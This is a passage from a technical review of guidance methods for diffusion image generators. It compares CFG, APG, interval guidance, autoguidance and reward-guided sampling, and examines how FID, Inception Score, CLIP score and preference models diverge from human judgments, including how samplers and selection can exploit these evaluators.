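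$$\Delta_\parallel=\frac{\langle\Delta,D\rangle}{\langle D,D\rangle}\,D,\qquad \Delta_\perp=\Delta-\Delta_\parallel$$

Adding the parallel part just rescales the predicted image. If $\Delta_\parallel$ points the same way as $D$ and is a tenth as long, guidance at $w=14$ multiplies every value by 2.4, much like turning up the contrast on a screen. In the paper's example pictures, applying only the parallel part raised saturation and barely changed quality, while applying only the orthogonal part improved quality without raising saturation.

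The paper's method, adaptive projected guidance (APG), shrinks the parallel part, by default to zero. It also caps the length of $\Delta$ at a set radius and uses "reverse momentum", which subtracts a fraction of the accumulated earlier updates from each new one. The split has to use predictions of the clean image, because projecting noise predictions gave almost the same pictures as CFG.

The table compares CFG and APG at the same guidance scales. Saturation is the average of the saturation channel, with colors expressed as hue, saturation and brightness.

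| Model and scale | FID, CFG | FID, APG | Recall, CFG | Recall, APG | Saturation, CFG | Saturation, APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, $w=3$ | 10.42 | 6.49 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| DiT, $w=3$ | 19.14 | 9.34 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, $w=9$ | 27.53 | 22.21 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, $w=14$ | 26.29 | 25.35 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

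EDM2-S is the small version of an ImageNet model from Nvidia. Its precision stayed at 0.85, while DiT's fell from 0.92 to 0.89.

Sadat and colleagues credit the projection with most of the reduction in saturation, but it accounts for a smaller share in their own tests. Without the projection, saturation on EDM2-S was 0.37, still far below CFG's 0.46, so the cap and reverse momentum must also reduce saturation. The cap contributes most to the improvement in FID, which rose to 7.93 without the cap, 6.85 without reverse momentum and 6.63 without the projection. Because the cap weakens the largest updates, some of its contribution may come from weaker guidance.

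In a simulation with two 500-dimensional Gaussian classes and exact scores, strong CFG still moved samples away from the true mean and reduced their variety. APG corrected both effects. Pavasovic and colleagues had found almost no overshoot in a similar setting with 200 dimensions. A higher scale or longer sampling steps might explain the difference.

### Small pushes that add up

In *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, Song and Lai (2025) looked for the part of the image that causes saturation. They used a filter to separate low frequencies, which hold broad areas of color and the overall layout, from high frequencies, which hold fine detail. Removing the high frequencies during sampling blurred the details but left the colors saturated.

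They then measured how much the low-frequency prediction changed at each location from one step to the next. Setting the slowest-changing regions to zero relieved the saturation, while doing the same to the fastest-changing regions did not and sometimes ruined the picture. Their explanation is that small pushes in a constant direction accumulate, whereas fluctuating ones largely cancel. For example, a push of 0.01 at each of 30 steps adds 0.3 to a pixel value, and a guidance scale of 4 increases that to 1.2, more than half of the range from −1 to 1. This would also explain why reverse momentum helps, since it subtracts what earlier steps added.

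Song and Lai's repair, LF-CFG, halves low-frequency guidance wherever the rate of change is less than one standard deviation above average. They estimate that this covers about two thirds of locations, but the figure would be 84% for the Gaussian distribution they assume. The method is therefore closer to a general reduction in low-frequency guidance than to a targeted repair. The table gives their results for Stable Diffusion XL.

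| Scale | FID, CFG | FID, APG | FID, LF-CFG | Saturation, CFG | Saturation, APG | Saturation, LF-CFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w=4$ | 91.35 | 92.54 | 91.67 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| $w=9$ | 96.35 | 93.08 | 90.94 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| $w=14$ | 112.68 | 105.83 | 94.20 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

Plain CFG had the best FID at $w=4$, and the same was true of Stable Diffusion 2.1, so both repairs are useful mainly at scales that are already too high. Raising the scale of plain CFG from 4 to 14 increased the CLIP score only from about 17.1 to 17.4, a small gain compared with the damage.

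### Guidance at middle noise levels only

Repeated compositions have a different cause from saturated colors. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues showed this with one-dimensional data and exact denoisers. Guidance at $w=5$ pushed the samples far outside the distribution while the noise was still heavy. This same early push sends samples to the edge of a class, and here it made one of the two clusters in the requested class almost disappear. Turning guidance off at high noise levels restored the cluster, while turning it off at low noise levels changed little. The denoisers had no errors and the data had no pixel limits, so neither a faulty evaluator nor out-of-range values could have caused the cluster to shrink.

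"Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality in Diffusion Models" applies CFG only while the noise level is between two limits and uses ordinary conditional sampling elsewhere. On 512-pixel ImageNet, this improved the best FID from 2.23 to 1.68 for EDM2-S, from 1.81 to 1.40 for EDM2-XXL (the largest version), and from 3.04 to 2.40 for DiT. For EDM2-XXL, the best setting guided only 6 of the 32 steps, at a scale of 1 instead of 0.2. Recall rose while precision hardly changed, so most of the gain came from restored variety.

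The upper limit also affects color. In Stable Diffusion XL at $w=15$, guidance at high noise levels simplified the layout and saturated the colors. When guidance started too late, the scenes became cluttered and the colors bland. At very large scales, restricting guidance did not remove saturation entirely.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also tested switching guidance on or off at a single step. These tests underestimated the harm, which suggests it builds up over consecutive steps, as in Song and Lai's account of color.

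### Guiding with a weaker model

Guidance might improve images without making them fit the label better. In CFG, the conditional prediction differs from the unconditional one both because it uses the label and because it is more accurate. The unconditional model has a harder task and usually gets little of the training. For EDM2-S, FID is 2.56 with labels and 11.67 without.

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, separated the two differences. Their method, autoguidance, replaces the unconditional model with a smaller, less-trained version of the main model and gives both the same label:

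$$\tilde D=D_{\text{main}}+w\,(D_{\text{main}}-D_{\text{weak}})$$

"Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself" argues that diffusion training heavily penalizes a model for missing any of the training data, so a model with limited capacity spreads its probability too widely and produces malformed outliers. A weaker version of the model spreads its probability even more widely, so moving toward images that are more likely under the main model than under the weaker one should lead back toward the real data.

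Autoguidance works only if the two models make the same kind of error. Suppose the main prediction is off by $e$ and the weak one by $2e$. Guidance then leaves an error of $(1-w)e$, which is zero at $w=1$. If the weak model's error is an unrelated $f$, the result is off by $(1+w)e-wf$, and guidance generally increases the error.

Karras and colleagues tested the condition by damaging EDM2-S. Adding 10% to the noise level of its inputs worsened FID from 2.56 to 3.96. Guiding the damaged model with a copy that had 20% added restored FID to 2.56, and the best scale was 1, as the simple calculation predicts. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, gave a similar result. When one model had dropout and the other had extra noise, guidance did not help.

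The table shows results for undamaged models on 512-pixel ImageNet, each at its best guidance scale. The DINOv2 distance is calculated like FID, but with features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels.

| Model and guidance | FID | DINOv2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, none | 2.56 | 68.64 |
| EDM2-S, CFG | 2.23 | 52.32 |
| EDM2-S, CFG at middle noise levels | 1.68 | 46.25 |
| EDM2-S, autoguidance | 1.34 | 36.67 |
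| EDM2-XXL, none | 1.91 | 42.84 |
| EDM2-XXL, autoguidance | 1.25 | 24.18 |
| EDM2-S without labels, none | 11.67 | 209.53 |
| EDM2-S without labels, autoguidance | 3.86 | 90.39 |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence that guidance can correct the generator's own errors, because there is no label to satisfy. With labels, autoguidance also improved both measures more than CFG did. We can't infer from this what fraction of CFG's benefit is error correction, since both measures also penalize CFG for reducing variety. Karras and colleagues did not report precision, recall or human ratings.

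Autoguidance still follows an implicit classifier, but one that separates the main model's images from the weaker model's. The method requires a suitable weaker model, which developers of large image generators seldom release. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) proposes using the main model with dropout enabled as the weaker model, on the hypothesis that dropout enlarges the model's existing errors. Karras and colleagues had no success when they made a guiding model by artificially degrading the main one, so whether dropout works may depend on how the model was trained.

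### Learned and adaptive scales

If guidance partly corrects errors, the right amount should depend on how large the errors are. Galashov, Pokle and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model*, trained a small network to choose the scale for each label and sampling step, while the diffusion model stayed fixed. Training works as follows:

1. Take a real image and add noise up to some level.
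2. Denoise it to a lower level with the current guidance scale.
3. Compare the result with the same image after adding only that lower level of noise.
4. Adjust the scale to bring the two distributions closer.

The target is the distribution of real images, not the tilted distribution, so a positive scale means that guidance is compensating for errors in the network or the denoising step.

On 64-pixel ImageNet, FID was 4.46 without guidance, 2.40 with the best constant scale and 2.11 with guidance only at middle noise levels. A learned scale that varied only with the step reached 2.07, and one that also varied with the class reached 1.99. The learned scale was zero throughout for prairie chickens but high for much of the process for paintbrushes. Most of the improvement over a constant scale came from choosing when to guide, and a smaller part came from choosing which classes to guide.

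Koulischer, Handke and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models*, instead calculate a scale for each sample as it develops. They assume that the learned conditional distribution is a mixture of the true one, with weight $\pi$, and the unconditional one. Removing the unconditional share gives CFG with a variable scale:

$$w(x_t)=\frac{1-\pi}{R(x_t)-(1-\pi)},\qquad R(x_t)=\frac{p_\theta(x_t\mid y)}{p_\theta(x_t)}$$

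With $\pi=0.9$, the scale is 0.01 when a sample is ten times as likely with the label as without it ($R=10$), 0.11 when the label makes no difference ($R=1$), and 1 when $R$ falls to 0.2. The sampler estimates $R$ by tracking which model, conditional or unconditional, better predicted each step, and a cap keeps the scale from growing without limit. Guidance therefore fades once a sample scores highly under the implicit classifier, whereas a constant scale keeps multiplying whatever difference remains between the two models' predictions. On 512-pixel ImageNet, this method clearly outperformed CFG and was competitive with guidance applied only at middle noise levels. It also gave complex prompts more guidance than simple ones.

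### How much of the damage is repairable

The repairs can be combined. For EDM2-S at $w=3$, Sadat and colleagues report that restricting CFG to middle noise levels lowered FID from 10.42 to 7.49, APG alone lowered it to 6.49, and using both lowered it to 5.29. The combination raised recall from 0.48 to 0.65 and lowered precision by only 0.01. So changing how the sampler applied the evaluator's signal removed about half of the FID at this scale, without any change to the evaluator.

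Saturated color seems to be the easiest fault to fix, and it probably isn't mainly an exploit of the evaluator. When Sadat and colleagues replaced CFG with APG, a classifier's accuracy on the ImageNet samples fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, and the CLIP score for Stable Diffusion stayed at 0.31. Images evidently don't need the extra saturation to get high ratings from these networks. A stricter test would compare the implicit classifier's ratings of the same images before and after the fix.

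Lost variety is harder to restore because asking for a higher rating causes some of the loss. Galashov and colleagues also learned guidance scales for a text-to-image model and tested them on COCO, a set of captioned photographs. A constant scale of 7.5 worsened FID from 24.74 without guidance to 31.2, while raising the CLIP score from 0.278 to 0.306. Learned scales improved FID to 18.01, but the CLIP score was only 0.295. Adding the CLIP score to the training objective brought it back to 0.306 but worsened FID to 28.37. Better scheduling could undo some of the damage at that CLIP score, but most of the FID gain disappeared when the objective included CLIP.

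## When automatic measures and human judges disagree

FID and CLIP score can disagree, and neither reveals which pictures people would choose. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, put such a disagreement to human judges. Their text-to-image diffusion model had 3.5 billion parameters and drew pictures at 64 by 64 pixels, which a second diffusion model enlarged to 256 by 256. They steered it either with CFG or with CLIP guidance, which follows an external evaluator. If $f(x)$ and $g(c)$ are CLIP's vectors for an image and a caption, CLIP guidance shifts the mean of each step along the gradient of their dot product:

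$$\hat\mu=\mu+w\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\big(f(x_t)\cdot g(c)\big)$$

This is the guided step of classifier guidance, with the caption match replacing a label's log probability. As the guide, Nichol and colleagues used a "noised CLIP", a version of CLIP they had trained on noisy images.

### CLIP guidance against CFG

CFG did better than CLIP guidance on most automatic measures. At nearly every setting, it reached a higher Inception Score for a given FID and higher precision for a given recall. But CLIP guidance raised CLIP score much further than CFG did at the same FID.

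A public CLIP network, separate from the guiding network, computed the CLIP score. But the two networks had the same training objective, and half of the guiding network's main training data came from the public network's dataset. Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples that also fooled the public network.

To test this, Nichol and colleagues showed people two pictures and asked which looked more photorealistic or which better matched the caption. A tie counted as half a win for each. People first compared different scales of each method, with 1,000 comparisons for photorealism and 500 for caption match. They then compared the two methods at their best scales, with 1,000 comparisons per question. The best scale was 2 for both methods, although the two scales multiply different quantities.

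They summarized the votes as Elo ratings, which come from chess. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%.

| Guidance | Elo, photorealism | Elo, caption match |
|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP guidance | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| CFG | 82.7 | 110.9 |

CLIP guidance leads unguided sampling by 135.5 Elo points on caption match, an expected win rate of about 69%, so part of the higher CLIP score reflected a real improvement. On photorealism, its expected win rate is only 52%, a lead small enough that it could be due to chance.

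Human judges, however, would prefer CLIP guidance to CFG in only about 38% of comparisons on caption match and 29% on photorealism. CLIP score is supposed to measure caption match, yet it favored the method that people judged worse at it. The comparison used CLIP guidance at the scale people liked best rather than the scale with the highest CLIP score.

The guide was trained on noisy images, but its rating still rose by more than people's judgments justified, so noise training does not always prevent this kind of disagreement.

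The same votes are good evidence that CFG improves pictures, which the ImageNet sweep by Ho and Salimans could not establish because it had no human ratings. Nichol and colleagues also tested a smaller model with 300 million parameters. Guidance raised its Elo rating by 160 points for photorealism and 207 for caption match. Switching to the larger model, which has more than ten times as many parameters, raised each rating by only about 108 points without guidance.

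People also preferred stronger guidance than the $w=0.5$ that gave the best FID. They chose $w=2$ for the large model and slightly preferred $w=3$ for the small one. FID penalizes lost variety, which a person comparing two pictures can't see, so the disagreement doesn't make FID wrong. When Nichol and colleagues asked a smaller version of the model for "a religious place", it tended to draw church-like buildings, and CFG strengthened the tendency. People could prefer the picture of a church in every comparison even if the model had almost stopped drawing temples and mosques.

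### Noised CLIP, public CLIP and reranking

Before GLIDE, artists had guided diffusion models with the public CLIP, which had not been trained on noisy images. To get recognizable pictures, they had to add image augmentations and extra loss terms. Nichol and colleagues compared a popular program of this kind with a simpler method, in which a CLIP model trained on noisy images guided an ImageNet diffusion model without these additions. They judged the simpler method's pictures to be at least as good.

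This agrees with Shen and colleagues' finding that noise-trained classifiers have more recognizable gradients. But the evidence is a set of sample pictures with no votes from human judges, and the two methods used different diffusion models.

CLIP can also improve results without any gradient, through reranking. A generator makes many pictures for a caption, and only the ones CLIP scores highest are kept. Nichol and colleagues compared GLIDE, using CFG, with DALL-E, an earlier OpenAI generator that is not a diffusion model. They tested DALL-E with and without reranking. The table shows how often people preferred DALL-E to GLIDE. A lower temperature makes DALL-E pick its more probable choices more often.

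| DALL-E's pictures | Photorealism | Caption match |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no reranking | 9% | 17% |
| Temperature 1, reranked | 11% | 29% |
| Temperature 0.85, no reranking | 16% | 20% |
| Temperature 0.85, reranked | 13% | 31% |

Reranking clearly improved caption match but had no consistent effect on photorealism. The gain in people's votes for caption match converts to about 100 to 120 Elo points, close to the 135 points that CLIP guidance gained over unguided sampling. The risks differ, because reranking can only choose among pictures the generator already makes, while CLIP guidance can push a picture toward something the generator would almost never produce. Nichol and colleagues did not compare the CLIP scores of reranked and guided pictures, so the votes don't show which method inflates the score more.

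Another of their tests shows that human judgments of caption match are imperfect too. DALL-E's image compressor blurs its pictures, so Nichol and colleagues passed GLIDE's pictures through the same compressor. At temperature 1, GLIDE's win rate against reranked DALL-E fell from 89% to 72% on photorealism, and also from 71% to 63% on caption match. Blur removes fine detail but leaves most objects in place, so people probably judged caption match partly by how good the pictures looked. This may also explain some of CFG's lead over CLIP guidance on caption match.

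### Inception Scores above those of real photographs

Inception Score has a natural reference point that CLIP score lacks, the value for real ImageNet photographs. Its definition is

$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

where $p(y\mid x)$ is the Inception network's prediction for one image and $p(y)$ is its average prediction over all images. If the 1,000 classes are equally common in that average, the score equals 1,000 divided by $e^H$, where $H$ is the average entropy of the predictions. One can read $e^H$ as the number of classes among which Inception is undecided for a typical image.

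In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), Yang, Geng and colleagues measured an Inception Score of 232.2 for 50,000 real photographs at 256 by 256 pixels. Inception's predictions are therefore about as uncertain as an even choice among 4.3 classes. Real photographs often contain several objects or show one from an odd angle.

At the same resolution, Dhariwal and Nichol's conditional model scored below the real photographs at scale 1 but reached 284 at scale 10, or 3.5 classes. *Guidance Matters* (2026) reports 474.9 for the ImageNet model DiT with CFG at $w=3$, or 2.1 classes, but doesn't state the resolution. Such comparisons across papers are rough, since Santurkar and colleagues' value for real photographs was about 100 points higher. But Yang and colleagues also measured many leading generators with a single procedure, and all scored above the real photographs, at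 257 to 319.

A generator that reproduced the distribution of real photographs exactly would score about 232. A higher score means the pictures are easier to classify than real photographs, for example because each shows a single object from a familiar angle. A rising score may reflect clearer objects until it reaches about 232. After that, the samples are moving away from the data in at least this respect, and the score no longer measures realism.

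Precision has the same problem. The real photographs had a precision of 0.75, and all the generators in the comparison scored between 0.76 and 0.82. A precision above that of real photographs suggests that a model produces too few unusual pictures.

Yang and colleagues also tested how far they could push these measures by fine-tuning a generator directly on Inception-based scores, with a learning rate 100 times their usual one. Inception Score rose from 254.6 to 660 and FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09, but the pictures got worse, with obvious artifacts and unnatural colors. Researchers often report these two measures together, but both use the Inception network, so their agreement was weak evidence of quality.

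### Lowering FID without better pictures

If the Inception features of real images have mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, and those of generated images have mean $\mu_g$ and covariance $\Sigma_g$, the formula for FID is

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big)$$

The features FID uses come from the layer just before Inception computes its class scores, so they mostly hold information that helps tell ImageNet classes apart. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) found that for pictures of human faces, which have no ImageNet class, FID was most sensitive to regions outside the face, where Inception detected objects such as seat belts, bow ties and academic caps.

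They then lowered FID without changing the generator:

1. Generate 250,000 pictures and compute their Inception features.
2. Give each picture a weight, and adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimize the FID of the weighted set.
3. Draw 50,000 pictures, using the weights as probabilities.

FID fell by 66% for faces, from 5.30 to 1.78, and by 72% for pictures of places. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw no clear improvement in the pictures, although a drop this large would normally count as a breakthrough. Pictures with the largest and smallest weights had visible defects about equally often. When the researchers computed the same distance with CLIP's features instead of Inception's, it fell by only 4% for faces and 11% for places. Most of the improvement was therefore specific to networks trained on ImageNet classes. Selecting pictures, without using gradients to alter them, was enough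 to exploit FID.

The same thing can happen by accident. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared two face generators with similar FID, StyleGAN2 and Projected FastGAN. Projected FastGAN, which had been trained with the help of a network trained on ImageNet, produced faces with many more distortions. An earlier survey had also found that people preferred StyleGAN2's faces, and the distance based on CLIP's features gave the same ranking.

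Classifier guidance on ImageNet, like FID, uses a network trained on ImageNet classes, so some of its gains in FID could come about this way. The size of the effect is unknown, because the resampling tests used faces, cats, cars, places and dogs rather than ImageNet pictures, which are at least supposed to show those classes.

### Testing the measures against people

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test of these measures, reported in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They collected 207,000 answers by showing more than 1,000 paid participants one picture at a time, either real or from one of 41 generators, and asking whether it was real or fake. The share of wrong answers measures realism, since more convincing fakes cause more mistakes.

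Outside CIFAR-10, no common measure based on Inception's features correlated strongly with how often people failed to tell generated images from real ones. On most datasets, diffusion models fooled people more often than GANs did, but FID often ranked the GANs higher. Differences in variety did not explain the mismatch. Even precision, which is supposed to measure fidelity alone, was not consistently higher for generators that fooled people more. This weakens the evidence for guidance methods whose main reported gain is in precision.

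Stein and colleagues recommended replacing Inception with DINOv2, whose distances agreed much better with human judgments. DINOv2 and human judges still disagreed about strong guidance. People trying to tell DiT's pictures from real ones were wrong 33% of the time at $w=3$ and 29% at $w=0.5$, but the strongly guided version had the worse DINOv2 distance. Stein and colleagues attributed this to its lower variety within each class, which their participants could not see.

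Inception's features can track human judgment better than DINOv2's. In one comparison in *Anomaly Score* (2023), FID had a correlation of −0.71 with people's mistakes when it used Inception's features and −0.54 when it used DINOv2's, where −1 would be perfect. The paper still used DINOv2 for its main comparisons, because Inception does poorly on ImageNet generators.

Yang and colleagues used such distances as training targets. They fine-tuned copies of one generator, each to reduce the distance in a different network's features. They trained no copy on CLIP's features, so the CLIP column below is the most independent check. That column gives the distance as a multiple of the distance for real photographs outside the reference set.

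| Features used in training | FID | Inception Score | Distance by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 254.6 | 23.3 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 294.5 | 21.1 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 347.1 | 15.8 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 344.0 | 13.2 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 399.4 | 10.8 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 307.8 | 9.8 |
| Real photographs | 1.68 | 232.2 | 1.0 |

Training on Inception's features gave the best FID, better even than that of real photographs, but hardly changed the distance measured with CLIP. The three copies trained on DINOv2, MAE (which learned by filling in hidden parts of images) or SigLIP2 alone had worse FID than the original generator, yet Yang and colleagues judged that these copies produced objects with better structure. Training on SigLIP2 greatly improved the distance measured with CLIP, possibly in part because both networks learned by matching images with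 text.

Human judges confirmed that a low FID is not enough to show that generated images match real photographs. In 2,929 votes by 17 participants, the strongest generator in the study lost to real photographs, even though its FID was better (0.77, compared with 1.68 for the photographs).

### Do preference models favor strong guidance?

Text-to-image researchers now rely heavily on preference models such as HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore, which are trained on human votes to predict which of two pictures people would choose. Given this training, one might expect them to penalize the garish pictures that strong guidance produces.

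*Guidance Matters* tested this with Stable Diffusion XL. HPSv2, ImageReward and CLIP scores all increased as $w$ rose from 4.5 to 19. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", the HPSv2 score was 31.5 at $w=4.5$, 32.2 at $w=9$ and 32.6 at both $w=14$ and $w=19$, although the picture had visibly deteriorated. Neither PickScore nor an aesthetic predictor that ignores the prompt rose steadily over this range.

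Color explains part of the disagreement between automatic measures and human judges. When researchers changed only the saturation of 20 real photographs, the HPSv2 and ImageReward ratings each rose significantly with saturation for 14 of them.

This bias can make a new guidance method look better than it is. Many methods push the sample further along the CFG direction than their nominal scale suggests. Let $\Delta$ be the conditional noise prediction minus the unconditional one, and $\tilde\varepsilon$ the prediction that a method actually uses. Its effective scale, in the convention where $w=0$ is conditional sampling, is

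$$w_e=\frac{\langle\tilde\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing),\,\Delta\rangle}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}-1$$

averaged over the sampling steps. *Guidance Matters* compared eight methods with CFG at its usual scale of 4.5, and again with CFG at each method's effective scale. It averaged the win rates from five automatic ratings. On the largest set, with 3,200 prompts, only one method still won more than 55% of comparisons at matched scales.

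One of the eight methods was a decoy designed to raise the ratings without improving the pictures. It blanks out half of the prompt's words at random and steers the image away from the altered prompt. Under HPSv2, the decoy beat ordinary CFG on 67% of the prompts, but on only 47% when the guidance scale was matched. Under the newer HPSv3, its win rate fell from 59% to 49% on a smaller set.

Automatic measures may also underrate an improvement. HPSv2 scored APG, Sadat and colleagues' method for reducing saturation, above ordinary CFG on only 20% of the prompts in one set. *Guidance Matters* attributes this to HPSv2's bias toward saturated colors. But the paper's average score for those prompts is slightly higher for APG (28.70) than for CFG (28.51), so the 20% figure needs checking.

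*Guidance Matters* used no human raters, so it cannot show whether preference models favor strong guidance more than people do. The GLIDE votes favored $w=2$, far below 19, but those votes were on pictures from a different and much older generator. People also like colorful pictures, so a model that rewards saturation may be predicting their votes correctly. Stronger guidance also helps pictures match their prompts. In an automatic test of whether pictures contain the requested objects, numbers and colors, CFG passed 55.8% of the time at $w=4.5$ and more often at every higher scale tested, up to 59.6%. The models plausibly do favor strong guidance more than people do, given how damaged some of the highly rated pictures look, but the evidence so far is the researchers' visual judgment.

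Preference models can also learn biases that have little to do with picture quality. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 rate attractive faces higher, even when the caption is just "a photo of a face". CLIP, which many of these models are built on, served as a control and did not show the pattern, so the bias seems to come from the training on human preferences.

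Human votes are also an imperfect measure of how well a picture matches its prompt. In a survey for *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), people saw six pictures for each prompt. When several were plausible, they tended to choose the most distinctive one rather than the one that best matched the prompt.

### Current practice

Researchers still use FID and CLIP score, but they now report other measures alongside them. *Rectified-CFG++ for Flow Based Models* (2025), which proposes a guidance method, reports FID, CLIP score, an aesthetic rating, ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and a user study. Several of these ratings can rise together when guidance gets stronger, so the measures are less independent than their number suggests.

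For ImageNet, Yang and colleagues propose averaging the distance ratios from six networks trained in different ways. On this scale, real photographs score 1. They don't regard the average as a replacement for human judgment, because a generator could exploit weaknesses that all six networks share. During training, *AdvFD* (2026) keeps updating the network that measures the distance, to expose faults that fixed networks miss. It then checks the results with networks that weren't used in training.

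Blind votes are the most direct check, but the studies that use them vary widely in size. *SCALE* (2026) asked 20 people about 15 pairs each, for 300 votes. Even if the votes were independent, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. *FOCUS* (2025) collected 2,000 judgments from 50 people, which would reduce the margin to about 2 points. It also asked first whether a picture showed all the subjects in the prompt correctly. A specific question makes people less likely to reward the more striking picture.

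A blind vote doesn't correct for differences in guidance strength. If one method has a higher effective scale, people may prefer its images because the guidance is stronger, the same problem as in Kawar and colleagues' survey of robust guides. Matching the effective scales before the vote would remove most of that difference.

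## Steering with reward models during sampling

The preference models that researchers use to compare guidance methods can also steer the sampler. They usually learn from human votes by fitting the formula

$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

where $r$ is the reward. Only differences in reward matter here, so the formula sets no maximum. A classifier's log probability can't exceed 0, and its gradient fades as the probability approaches 1. A reward can keep rising, and its gradient can keep pushing. Some reward models do have a limited range in practice. For ImageReward, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, give it as −2 to 2.

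Human votes are expensive, so preference models usually learn from fewer examples than ImageNet classifiers do. People also vote on finished pictures, whereas a sampler has to choose a direction while the image is still mostly noise. The number it needs at that point is

$$h_t(x_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[e^{w\,r(x_0)}\,\big|\,x_t\big]$$

This average also appears in the exact guidance term for classifiers, and probability theorists call it Doob's h-function. *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform* (2026) explains that adding $\nabla\log h_t$ to the score changes the generator's distribution into the tilted one. But $h_t$ has no closed form, as *Steepest Guidance* (2026) points out, so every practical method must estimate it or do without.

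### Following the reward's gradient

The most direct method is training-free guidance with a reward model as the evaluator. According to *RadAG* (2026), using this method with a model that works on compressed images requires a backward pass through the reward model, the decoder and the whole generator at every step. In a test by Singhal and colleagues, the guidance raised the time per image from 2.4 to 20 seconds.

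A related method estimates $h_t$ from a few randomly drawn clean images that could have produced $x_t$. *Are we really tilting?* analyzes the one-image case for a Gaussian generator with variance $\sigma^2$ and a reward of $-(x-a)^2$, which is highest at $a$. The tilted distribution has variance $\sigma^2/(1+2w\sigma^2)$, while the guided samples have variance $\sigma^2e^{-2w\sigma^2}$. At $w\sigma^2=3$, the tilted variance is 14% of the original and the guided variance is 0.25%. Tilting moves the mean 86% of the way to $a$, while guidance overshoots, moving it about 126% of the way.

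The reward in this example has no errors to exploit, so the overshoot comes entirely from the sampler. Drawing more images at each step helps very little. The paper proves that using $k$ images instead of one moves the samples by a distance that grows at most like $\sqrt{\log k}$, while the amount of computation grows in proportion to $k$.

A cheaper repair weakens guidance while the finished image is still uncertain. It replaces $w$ with

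$$w_t=\frac{w}{1+2w\sigma_t^2}$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the clean images that could have produced $x_t$. This is exact for a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. For real images the variance is unknown, so the user has to tune it. In the paper's tests with the text-to-image model FLUX, typical settings let the weight rise from about 33 under pure noise to 100 at the end.

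In one of these tests, the reward was the average blueness of the picture. Ordinary guidance removed the orange from a fox's fur, while the weakened version kept the fox orange and made its sweater and background blue. In another, the reward was brightness inside a circle at the top right, and ordinary guidance removed a welder from the picture. The evidence is four pictures per setting, judged by eye. Both rewards are simple formulas that measure exactly what they are supposed to, so the damage came from what they left out.

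### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N generates $N$ images independently and keeps the one with the highest reward, so it needs no gradient. DALL-E used this method, with CLIP ranking the images.

A short calculation gives its distance from the generator. Let $u$ be the fraction of the generator's images that have a lower reward than a given image. For a random image, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$, its density is $Nu^{N-1}$, and the average of $\log u$ is $-1/N$. The KL divergence is therefore

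$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log N+(N-1)\log u\big]=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

This formula assumes that no two images have the same reward. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound in general, since ties can only reduce the divergence. The bound is 0.64 nats at $N=4$, 1.84 at $N=16$ and 4.55 at $N=256$. Beyond that, each doubling of $N$ adds about 0.69 nats.

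Selection also makes no image more than $N$ times as probable as it was. If the generator produces television static with probability $10^{-30}$, best-of-256 returns static with probability at most $2.6\times10^{-28}$, however high its reward. But this gives little protection against an exploit that the generator produces fairly often. The three-image generator from the corgi example shows what happens:

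| $N$ | Vague dog | Passable corgi | Fur texture | Evaluator's average rating | Average recognition by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 65.6% | 30.4% | 3.9% | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 12.2% | 69.6% | 18.2% | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| 256 | under 0.001% | 7.6% | 92.4% | 0.96 | 0.05 |

The fur texture has the highest rating, so it is selected whenever it appears among the candidates. If each draw has a 1% chance of producing it, it appears at least once in 256 draws 92.4% of the time. Sampling with a large $N$ is in effect a search for the evaluator's worst mistakes among the images the generator can plausibly make.

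Selection also reduces variety. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper limit of $N-1-\log N$ on the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the generator to the selected images, which is 249 nats at $N=256$. Selection makes no image more than 256 times as common, but it almost eliminates images with an ordinary reward.

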